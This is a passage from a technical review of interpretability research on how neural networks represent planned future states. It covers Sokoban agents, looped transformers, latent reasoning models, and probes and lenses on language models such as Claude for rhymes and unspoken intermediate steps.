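A probe that reads one square of the middle layer predicts box pushes very well. Reading the neighbouring squares too adds little, so most of the information about a square's future is at that square.

The baseline is a little too easy to beat, because the hidden state at one square can contain information from the whole board, which the baseline never receives. Some of the gap could come from this mixing alone. A network with random weights, like the one Jenner and colleagues used as a control for Leela, would be a stricter test. But mixing by untrained filters would not explain why the probes became more accurate during training, over the same period that the agent began to benefit from extra thinking time.

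The researchers also tested whether the agent stores its plan as an ordered list of actions, such as left, left, up. They trained larger probes, which read a whole layer at once, to predict the action one to ten steps ahead. These did only slightly better than probes that read the input board. The agent therefore seems to store where things will move but not when, at least not in a form that a linear probe can read.

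### Routes that grow and change

Bush and colleagues applied the probes at every tick and watched plans form. Routes grew from boxes towards targets, or from targets back towards boxes, until they met. Several routes often grew during the same tick.

Some routes appeared and then disappeared. In one level, the first decoded plan pushed a box down a corridor to the nearest target. The box would have blocked the corridor, so the agent could never have reached another box and target. Over the next ticks, a longer route that avoided the corridor replaced this one. In other levels, the routes for two boxes at first led to the same target, and then one switched to a different target.

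These abandoned routes are the kind of rejected candidate that Wichers and colleagues hoped to reveal. The probes were trained only on pushes that the agent made, yet they also show routes that it never followed. However, abandoned routes have no labels, so the F1 scores don't measure how accurately the probes read them.

Most of these examples come from levels that the researchers designed to make plans easy to see, and they chose which ones to show. In a more systematic test, they placed a box beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the nearby target blocks the corridor. The agent solved at least half of these levels without extra time when the corridor was 2 squares long, but had to stand still for three steps first when it was 14 squares long. This delay would be expected if a route grows back from the far end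 and takes time to reach the entrance. But any computation that passes information from square to square would also take longer in a long corridor, so the test doesn't rule out simpler explanations.

The agent also changed its plan when, partway through a level, the researchers added a wall across its route. When they removed a wall and opened a shorter route, the agent took it in some levels and kept to the old route in others.

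In a 2024 study of a similar DRC, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the agent sometimes gives itself more time to compute by walking in a circle near the start of a level without touching a box, even though it loses points for every step. During these circles, the F1 score of the decoded plan rose by 0.96 percentage points per step, compared with 0.60 at similar times outside them. When the researchers made the agent stand still for six steps at the start, about 75% of the early circles disappeared.

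### Writing a different plan into the network

A probe has a vector $w_k$ for each answer *k*, such as "right" or "never". To write that answer into a square, Bush and colleagues added the vector to the hidden state there:

$$h_{x,y} \rightarrow h_{x,y} + w_k.$$

The researchers designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the vector for "never" at squares on the short route and the vector for a single direction at the start of the long route. The intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. In one set of 200 levels, the two routes were for the agent, and in another set they were for a box. The researchers repeated the experiments with random vectors of a similar size.

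| Layer | Agent's route: probe vectors | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is much stronger evidence than the probes alone, and it goes further than the experiments on Leela, because the researchers could insert part of a plan and the agent would carry it out to the end of the level. In the examples they show, the decoded plan also changed to the long route. The random vectors sometimes worked too, perhaps because any large disturbance on the short route can make the agent less likely to take it, but their success varied a lot from one set to the next.

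The levels were simple, so the network may be harder to steer in ordinary play. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on difficult levels with a more precise intervention. Writing a new direction for a box changed the agent's action as intended in 49.3% of cases on average. The figure rose to 82.5% when they counted a case as a success if at least one other direction worked without getting the box stuck. When they stopped intervening, the agent usually went back to a better plan.

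### Channels that hold one direction

A probe combines all 32 numbers at a square, so it doesn't show how the network organises them. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later looked at each number separately in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The values of one number across the whole board form a map called a channel, and the three layers have 96 channels in total. Many of these channels hold future movements in a single direction. For example, one channel is active on exactly the squares where the agent will push a box to the right.

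The researchers sorted the channels by hand. They called 59 of them path channels, of which 20 are for box movements, 10 are for the agent's movements and 29 combine several directions. Of the other 37, 8 show the positions of objects (mostly targets), 8 contain the agent's next action, and 21 had no clear meaning.

If the path channels store the plan, erasing their memory should hurt performance much more than erasing the other channels' memory. To test this, the researchers set the chosen channels' previous values to zero at each step, so those channels held only what the network could recompute from the current board. Clearing the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while clearing the 37 others reduced it by 10.5%. Clearing a random 37 of the path channels still caused a drop of 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

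Changing the box channels directly made the agent take a different action in 86.3% of cases, again counting any one of the alternative actions as a success. This rate is only slightly higher than the 82.5% for probes, but the method requires no trained vector. Changing the channels for the next action worked in up to 99.7% of cases. The policy head reads the next action from these channels, so this result is unsurprising, and it shows that a high success rate alone is not evidence of a plan.

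Some path channels hold movements in the near future, and others hold later ones. This lets the network store two boxes' routes through the same square. If one box will be pushed right through the square and another will later be pushed down through it, a long-term channel holds the downward push until the first box has passed. A short-term channel then holds it.

#### How the weights extend and prune a route

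Because each channel has a clear meaning, Taufeeque and colleagues could read part of the planning method from the weights between channels. A simplified version for boxes moving right along a row is

$$r_{\text{new}}(x) = r(x) + a\,r(x-1) + b\,r(x+1) + u(x),$$

where $r(x)$ is the activity of the "right" channel on square *x*, and *a* and *b* are positive weights. (The real network has several such channels and also passes their values through the gates of an LSTM.) The term $u(x)$ comes mainly from the encoder. It is positive near boxes and targets, which starts a route, and negative at obstacles.

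The weight *a* extends a route forwards. If the agent will push a box right from square 2, the box will land on square 3, so the agent may need to push it right from there too. The weight *b* extends a route backwards from a target in the same way. Other weights connect different channels and let a route turn, but they are smaller, so routes tend to go straight until something blocks them.

The same weights also remove bad routes. If a wall makes the "right" channel negative at the end of a route, the weight *b* carries this negative value back one square at a time until the route disappears and another can take its place.

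So the network has learned part of the game's rules: a push to the right moves a box one square to the right. It uses this rule to predict where a box will go without producing the resulting board. The researchers also showed that these weights matter for long plans. When they multiplied the weights by 1.4, an agent trained on 10-by-10 boards, including the outer walls, solved a 40-by-40 level. They found the same kinds of weights in four other networks trained from different starting points.

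### Two pushes in both formats

Suppose four squares lie in a row, with the agent on square 1, a box on square 2, and the target on square 4. The agent has to push the box right twice. The network could store this plan as two future boards or as marks on one map.

| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current board | Agent | Box | Empty | Target |
| Board after the first push | Empty | Agent | Box | Target |
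| Board after the second push | Empty | Empty | Agent | Box on target |
| Map of box pushes | – | Right | Right | – |

Someone who has the current board and the map can work out where the box will go. The box starts on square 2, where the mark sends it to square 3, and the mark there sends it to square 4. Square 4 has no mark, so the box stays there. Unlike a future board, the map doesn't have to include the walls, the targets or the boxes that won't move.

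The map also leaves out most of the timing. Suppose a second box elsewhere also needs two pushes. Each box can be in three places along its route, so the two boxes have nine possible arrangements. Any one order of the four pushes passes through only five of them, including the first and last, but the marks are the same for every order. Drawing the board after three pushes would therefore require choosing an order first. The agent's own planned steps and the difference between short-term and long-term channels give some clues, but Bush and colleagues note that the decoded plan usually doesn't show which path the agent will follow first.

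A turn makes the difference larger. If the box has to go right and then down, the agent must walk around it between the two pushes. This takes two extra moves, which add two future boards, but the map of box pushes still needs only two marks.

### What a decoder of whole boards would probably show

Judging from how the network works, a state decoder trained on the DRC's encoder would probably miss this plan. Testing this would require training such a decoder and applying it to the hidden states.

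The marks don't describe any single board. Even if the mark for a future push looked just like the encoder's format for a box, the decoder would draw boxes on squares 2 and 3 at once in the example. With four boxes on longer routes, it would draw four trails of boxes. A person might recognise these as routes, but an adversarial loss would train the decoder to remove them, because real levels never contain so many boxes.

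There is also little reason for the marks to look like the encoder's format in the first place. The strongest argument for the same-format hypothesis was that a recurrent layer *F* reads the encoder's output with the same weights that it later uses on its own output. This is true of a Game of Life network:

$$h_1 = F(E(s)), \qquad h_2 = F(h_1).$$

The DRC also uses the same weights at every tick, but it receives the encoder's output again each time, as a separate input:

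$$h_1 = F(E(s), h_0), \qquad h_2 = F(E(s), h_1).$$

Separate weights read the encoder's output and the hidden state, so the two can have completely different formats. The hidden state doesn't need to keep a copy of the current board, because the network can read the board again at every tick. This may be why only 8 of the 96 channels mainly show objects.

In the network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied, the encoder's format is largely arbitrary. The encoder contains only linear operations, so someone could scramble its output and undo the scrambling in the weights that read it, as with the imagined version of GPT-2 that rotates its vectors. The hidden states would stay the same, but a state decoder trained on the scrambled encodings would generally decode them differently. Training could still happen to produce matching formats for the encodings and hidden states, but the agent would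 gain nothing from it.

The separate input can't be the only reason for storing plans as marks. Bush and colleagues also trained an ordinary residual network with 24 blocks to play Sokoban. This network receives the board once and has no recurrent layers, so it is closer to the chess network that Wichers and colleagues tested. Probes found the same kinds of marks in it. Box marks were clearest around block 10 and agent marks around block 16, and writing in new marks could again change the agent's route. The researchers call these results preliminary. If they hold, a state decoder applied to this network might show the current board, which residual connections tend to preserve, and miss the plan stored on top of it. Its output might then resemble the flawed board copies that Wichers and colleagues got in chess.

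Marks on squares suit Sokoban particularly well because the walls and targets never move, and a push changes only the positions of the agent and one box. In a game where one move can change the whole board, storing complete future states might work better.

A probe gives the route of each Sokoban box, so a person can construct some future boards by using simple rules to move a box along its route on a picture of the current board. This does much of what a state decoder is meant to do, but only because the researchers first guessed that the network might store directions and trained probes to look for them.

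### Is it search?

The agent seems to meet the three conditions for planning that Bush and colleagues set, although their evidence that it evaluates plans consists mostly of examples. Whether it searches is more controversial. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC doesn't do this. They trained a probe to find the value of each plan, but it didn't work. They also found no sign of several plans at once, and the levels that needed more thinking time were not the ones where A*, a standard search algorithm, has to examine more positions.

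The later study resolves part of this doubt. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level in which a box could reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes were active in the path channels at first, but the slightly stronger one suppressed the other within two steps. When the researchers removed the weights through which the "down" and "right" channels inhibit each other, both routes stayed active. So the network can hold two plans at once and has a mechanism for choosing between them.

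It is less clear that the network chooses routes by their value. The researchers compare the activity in the path channels to a value function, because targets strengthen a route and obstacles weaken it. But the agent loses more points on a longer route, and the activity doesn't reflect this. The network usually prefers the shorter route because that route connects the box and the target first and can then suppress the other route. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

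The lack of a stored value seems a weak reason to deny that this is search. Breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm, also explores many routes at once and accepts the first that reaches the goal, without giving any of them a value. The DRC does something similar from both ends, though less thoroughly and with some biases, such as weights that favour "down" over "right" when two routes are equally good.

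Bush and colleagues' evidence that routes grow from both ends consists of selected examples, and a recent attempt to rediscover their results did not reproduce this finding. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it forms internal plans, without showing them the original paper. The agents' reports contained 75.8% of the paper's findings on average, but not the search from both ends. This omission is weak evidence against such a search, because the agents also struggled with other findings about how plans form, and the forward and backward weights in the later study support it directly. The agents' successes are not a fully independent replication, because Chung is an author of both papers and the original may have been in the language models' training data. The 11 criteria listed in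 the appendix can't serve as a general test for planning, because they are the original paper's findings, broken up for grading, and some only describe its methods, such as using a probe that reads a small part of the board.

If the network does search, its goal is built into its weights, which make it start routes at boxes and targets and keep the ones that connect. The goal is not stored as a number that one could read from a hidden state. Bush and colleagues tested the network on levels with no agent, where no plan could earn points. The network still formed routes from the boxes to the targets, and in some of these levels it later erased them.

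## Reading intermediate and planned states in language models

For a language model, the state of the environment is the text so far, and each word the model writes changes that state. The encoder is the matrix that turns tokens into vectors. A model that plans to end a line with "rabbit" could store just that word at an earlier position, much as the Sokoban agent stores a mark, instead of storing the whole future line. Under the same-format hypothesis, the stored word would resemble the encoder's vector for "rabbit". If the model uses the same matrix for input and output, its output head could then decode "rabbit" from that earlier position before the model writes it.

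A model has to store a planned word, such as "rabbit", while it writes other words. If the output head picks up the planned word too strongly at the last layer, the model will write it immediately, so the word must be weaker there than the next word, or stored in a different format. An intermediate result of a calculation is easier to store because the model uses it almost at once, before it writes anything.

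### Chains of links in looped transformers

*Beyond the Training Horizon* examines small transformers that apply the same three layers repeatedly. The models receive a starting state and a list of operations, and must give the final state. In the main task, the states are entities in a graph and the operations are relations that lead from one entity to another. Training rewards only the final answer, but the researchers know every intermediate entity. They read the hidden states with the model's own output head instead of training a probe.

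One model, called MR-Loop, adds the encoder's output *e* to the hidden state before every pass through its layers *B*, and the other, DR-Loop, receives it only once:

$$\text{MR-Loop: } h_{t+1} = B(h_t + e), \qquad \text{DR-Loop: } h_{t+1} = B(h_t), \quad h_0 = e.$$

MR-Loop keeps its current entity at the position where it will give the answer. After each pass, the output head decoded the next entity from that position with 100% accuracy, even on chains of 14 relations, after training on chains of at most 11. The researchers then replaced the vector at this position with one from a different chain. If the vector holds the current entity, the model should apply the next relation in the original chain to the other chain's entity. It did so in 100% of cases at the fifth relation and in 95.2% at the fourteenth.

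This experiment resembles the missing test on the Game of Life networks, in which a researcher would write an unrelated grid into the hidden state and check what follows. However, the new vector came from another run's hidden state, not directly from the encoder. The result shows that the model uses the entity it stores, but not that it would use the encoder's version of that entity.

DR-Loop is a better test of the same-format hypothesis. Its layers read the encoder's output on the first pass and their own output on later passes, which is the best reason to expect a shared format. Its output head also reuses the encoder's matrix, so a successful reading is also evidence for the encoder's format. On chains of 14 relations, each entity became readable at the position of the relation that leads to it, with a peak probability of at least about 0.90. Replacing the vector at the fifth relation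 with one from a chain that started elsewhere changed the next entity as predicted in 90.6% of cases and the final answer in 73.4%.

This is probably the clearest support for the hypothesis outside the Game of Life. But the shared matrix forces both ends of the model to use the same format, which the autoencoder loss also encouraged in the Game of Life networks. The task also suits the output head unusually well because a single token represents a whole state.

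#### Readable states that the model can no longer use

DR-Loop normally uses an entity soon after computing it. When researchers moved an entity's vector from a later pass to where the model needed it, the output head still identified the entity in 96.9% of cases, but the score for the correct next entity fell from 0.650 to 0.038. Adding a single direction that distinguishes newly computed vectors from older ones raised the score to 0.698.

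The vector therefore records both which entity it represents and whether that entity is ready for use, but the output head doesn't show whether it is ready. A state decoder for chess could have the same problem and show a position that the network was no longer using.

#### States that the model does not need

In another task, the model multiplies a running number by a given number, adds 1, and keeps the remainder after dividing by *M*. If *M* is 50 and the next multiplier is 10, running numbers of 3 and 8 both give 31, because 8 × 10 + 1 is 81, which leaves a remainder of 31. The model can therefore get the right result without distinguishing 3 from 8. If *M* is 11, different running numbers always give different results, unless the multiplier is a multiple of 11.

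MR-Loop handled long chains for both 11 and 50, but the output head recovered the intermediate numbers much more completely for 11. The model may have kept only information that could still affect the answer, which MuZero's training also allows.

#### CODI

CODI is a method for training a language model to reason in hidden vectors instead of text. One version, based on Llama 3.2 1B, takes six of these hidden steps before it answers. The steps have no known labels, so a reading of them is harder to check than one from the looped models.

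One informal test used a word problem in which a team of 3 recruits 5 new members, and then each member recruits 2 more. The logit lens showed 8 and 16, the two intermediate results. A tuned lens also showed 10 at the first, third and fifth steps, which the write-up treats as the final answer. But the correct total is 24, so it is unclear what the 10 represents. The readings of 8 and 16 are more convincing, though they come from a single problem and the test did not change the hidden steps.

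A tuned lens trained on ordinary text worked better on the hidden steps than one trained on the steps themselves. This might mean that the steps keep roughly the format of text, which would be useful for monitoring such models. It might also mean that the second lens overfitted, since its readings largely copied the final layer.

### Unspoken steps in Claude

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues use the J-lens, their corrected version of the logit lens, to read intermediate results in much larger models. They calculate

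$$J_\ell = \text{mean}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell J_\ell^{\top})\,W^{\top}\right),$$

where *L* is the last layer, *t′* is position *t* or any later one, and the mean covers many positions and prompts.

Unlike the logit lens, the J-lens also shows words that the hidden state tends to make more likely later in the text, so it is better suited to detecting planned words. It is a weaker test of the same-format hypothesis, however, because $J_\ell$ can convert a different format into the one the output head uses. Calculating $J_\ell$ requires no labels and no guess about what the model is planning.

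In one test, researchers prompted the model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then measured how strongly the hidden state pointed towards "spider" and towards "ant" and swapped the two values, leaving everything else unchanged. The answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

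Gurnee and colleagues tested whether swapping the direction for "spider" might change the answer directly, because that direction contains some of the direction for "8". They also swapped the answers for comparison. Swapping the unspoken step (here, the animal) took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model uses the animal to work out the number.

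The J-lens also showed several steps in the right order. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, it showed 21 first, 42 later, and 49 only in the last layers. The Game of Life networks also computed their intermediate grids in order, but they ran the same layers repeatedly, whereas the language model's steps appeared at different depths of a single forward pass.

#### What the J-lens misses

A model can use information that does not appear in the J-lens. When Claude continues a passage with lines of a fixed width, it has to track each line's length to break it in the right place. The J-lens showed no numbers during this task, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked Claude for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the readings, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

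The model had the information in both cases but only put it into a readable form when it had to report it. This seriously limits the use of an output head to find plans. A chess-playing language model that can describe its plan when asked might not store that plan in words while it chooses a move.

The readable part of a hidden state can strongly affect a model's answer. For each of 90 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, Gurnee and colleagues found a vector for the step by averaging hidden states from other prompts that implied it. They then split each vector into a part made up of J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for only 10–15% of the vector's variance, but swapping it produced the predicted answer in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they prevented the remainder from affecting the J-lens part, swapping the remainder produced the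 predicted answer in only 6% of cases.

### A rhyme chosen at the line break

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model continues, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model could choose the rhyme when it reaches the last word, or choose it beforehand and write the line to fit.

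The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that reproduces the work of some of the model's layers using 30 million features. Most features are inactive at any moment, and people label each one by looking at texts that activate it. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active. The researchers didn't have to specify in training which words the model would plan, so this method can find candidates they hadn't thought of. It also found "habit", a candidate that the model didn't use in the finished line.

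Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break made the model end the line with "habit" instead and changed the words leading up to it. Changing the features at any other position had no effect. In 25 randomly chosen poems, Lindsey and colleagues inserted "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time. One example they present as a success ends with "hare", so the feature may represent the animal as well as the exact word.

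This is very good evidence that the model can plan a word, hold two candidates at once and write towards one of them. How often it does so is less clear. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they investigated, either because the transcoder missed them or because the model did not plan.

The experiment also does not show whether the output head alone could have read the planned words, because the researchers identified the features by the texts that activate them. Results from the J-lens come closer to answering this. In Gurnee and colleagues' example, the first line ends with "night", the lens shows "fight" at the start of the second line, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ends that line with "the coming fight". When they replaced "fight" with "light", the model wrote "the morning light". At least in this example, the plan therefore affected the word before the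 rhyme, and a corrected version of the output head could read it.

#### Rhymes in other models

Models that write good rhymes may not plan them. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) tested the carrot couplet on Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The features for "habit" affected only the choice of the last word, so the researchers concluded that the model had improvised the rhyme.

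In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui tested Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models at more than ten sizes. They trained linear probes to predict the coming rhyme from the hidden state at the line break. The probes could read the rhyme in all three families, and more clearly in larger models. But when Ma and Rui patched the hidden states, they found that only Gemma-3-27B depended on this information. In the other models, the probes may have detected something correlated with the rhyme, such as the sound at the end of the first line.

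*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* defines planning more strictly, requiring the same representation to help cause both the planned word and the words that prepare for it. Some models met this definition in simple cases. For example, features for "accountant" made a model write "an" instead of "a". In couplets, models often identified a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead.

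By contrast, *What's the Plan?* reports that simple steering (adding a vector to the hidden state) can change the rhyme in many models. These results are compatible because steering shows that a model can use a planned word it is given, not that it normally supplies one itself. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* also reports that steering can bring out some planning, especially in larger models.

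### Planned tokens in code

Nainani and colleagues also looked for planning in 60 short programming tasks that Gemma-2-2B solves. They used features from sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild a model's activity from a few active features at a time. Each feature has a direction *d* in the hidden state, and the researchers multiplied it by the model's output matrix to see which tokens it promotes. A feature counts as a plan for a later token if it passes two tests:

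- The later token is among those that *d* promotes most strongly.
- Subtracting a multiple of *d* from the hidden state changes the next token and at least one token on the way to the later one, and removes the later token from the output.

In one task, the model has to arrange digits into the largest possible number. Before it writes "digits", a feature in layer 17 already promotes "sort", which comes shortly afterwards in `digits.sort()`. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model wrote a different program, which failed the tests.

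The method labelled 13 of the 60 tasks as planning and 11 as improvisation, while the other 36 fitted neither label clearly. The base model, before instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. In some cases its hidden states contained a plan towards the wrong token.

Not all the examples are convincing. One task asks for the *n*-th tetrahedral number, and the solution contains the factor (*n* + 2). The earliest feature labelled as a plan for the "2" is in layer 0, on the word "find". Language models process text from left to right, and the prompt mentions tetrahedral numbers only after that word, so the vector there can't contain a plan for the formula. The feature may just happen to promote "2" and affect the answer for some other reason. Each analysis involves 20,000 to 30,000 combinations of features and positions, so some are likely to promote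 a common token like this by chance. A comparison with equally strong random changes would show how often such features also pass the second test.

### How far ahead, and how many continuations

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, measure how much a model's earlier hidden states reveal about its later ones, without trying to read any particular word. They train a network to compress each group of hidden states into one of a fixed number of codes. They then calculate the mutual information between two codes:

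$$I(Z_A; Z_B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

Suppose there are two equally common codes. If the code before the answer always matches the code for a later part of the answer, their mutual information is 1 bit. If they match 90% of the time, it is about 0.53 bits, and if they match half the time, it is zero.

The tasks were a synthetic grammar, path-finding, and ordinary text. The hidden states before the answer contained information about tokens well beyond the next one when a task required looking further ahead, but mostly about the next token when local syntax was enough. They also contained information about correct continuations that the models did not write, and the amount varied with task difficulty and model quality.

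The second finding is similar to Lindsey and colleagues' observation of both "rabbit" and "habit", but less direct. A hidden state could contain information about an unused path because it represents the map from the prompt, even if the model never considers taking that path. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues accept that mutual information is not a direct measure of planning and compare only relative values. Mutual information also can't test the same-format hypothesis, because rotating all the hidden states would leave it unchanged.

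### A route through a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* studies GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model, as it moves through a grid towards a goal. The model receives the grid as text and writes out its reasoning before each move. The researchers trained a decoder on 3,000 labelled routes to predict the next ten moves from three hidden vectors. The decoder predicts all ten moves at once, so it cannot use one predicted move to predict the next.

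| First moves that must all be correct | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
| 5 | 7.3% | Lower than before reasoning | 0.1% |

The 7.3% is far above random guessing, which is a very weak baseline. In an open grid, a shortest route uses at most two of the four directions. If the agent chose between them at random, a decoder that could identify only those two directions would predict all five moves correctly about 3% of the time. The hidden states therefore seem to contain some information about the route, though perhaps not much more than the rough direction of the goal.

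After reasoning, the model's next move is almost certain, yet the decoder predicts it only two thirds of the time. The decoder may miss some of the information, or the model may retrieve the move from its written reasoning only just before outputting it. A language model can always reread earlier text, just as the Sokoban agent can reread the board at every tick, so it has less need to keep a complete plan in any one hidden state.

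The researchers also trained probes to reconstruct the current grid. This is close to what a state decoder does, except that it requires labels from the hidden states themselves. On 11-by-11 grids, a small neural network identified 75.7% of squares correctly, while a linear probe managed 39.1%. The researchers conclude that the model stores the map in a non-linear form, but their linear probe could not have succeeded. It receives the hidden state *h* and a square's coordinates (*x*, *y*), and gives each type of square *c* the score

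$$w_c \cdot h + a_c x + b_c y.$$

The hidden state adds the same amount to the score for "goal" on every square, so it can't affect where the probe places the goal. A separate linear probe for each square would be a fairer test.

The decoded maps put the agent and the goal within about two squares of their true positions on average. They also helped explain mistakes, since 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded one. But changing hidden states at a single layer, at the positions the probes read, did not change the agent's moves. The decoded maps and routes are therefore evidence that the model represents this information, but not that it uses the information to choose moves.

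### Output heads and trained decoders

For the same-format hypothesis, it matters how much help the researchers needed beyond the model's own output head:

| What researchers read | How they read it | Effect of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Entities along a chain (*Beyond the Training Horizon*) | The model's own output head | The next entity changed as predicted in most cases |
| Intermediate sums in CODI | The model's own output head | Not tested |
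| Unspoken steps and one rhyme (Gurnee and colleagues) | The output head after a correction calculated from the model | The answer changed as predicted in 54–70% of questions |
| Tokens planned in code (Nainani and colleagues) | The output matrix, applied to trained features | The planned token disappeared in 13 of 60 tasks |
| Rhymes in Claude (Lindsey and colleagues) | Trained features, labelled by people | The line ended with the inserted word in 70% of poems |
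| Rhymes in three model families (Ma and Rui) | Probes trained on labels | Only Gemma-3-27B depended on them |
| Routes and maps (*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation*) | Decoders trained on labels | Changes at a single layer had no effect |

The plain output head was enough to decode only intermediate results. Evidence for planned words and actions always came from a corrected output head, trained features or labelled probes. This fits the idea that a model has to store a planned word in a way that doesn't interfere with predicting the next one. However, most of these studies were not designed to test the plain output head on planned words, so its absence from their findings doesn't show that it would fail.

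A fairly easy direct test would be to apply the logit lens at the line break of many couplets and record the rank of the word that the model later uses as its rhyme. After a line ending in "night", any rhyming word might rank highly because of its sound alone, so the test should compare the chosen word with others that rhyme equally well. If "fight" ranked above "light" and "sight" mainly in the couplets that went on to end with "fight", the output head would be enough to decode a planned word, without a trained decoder.
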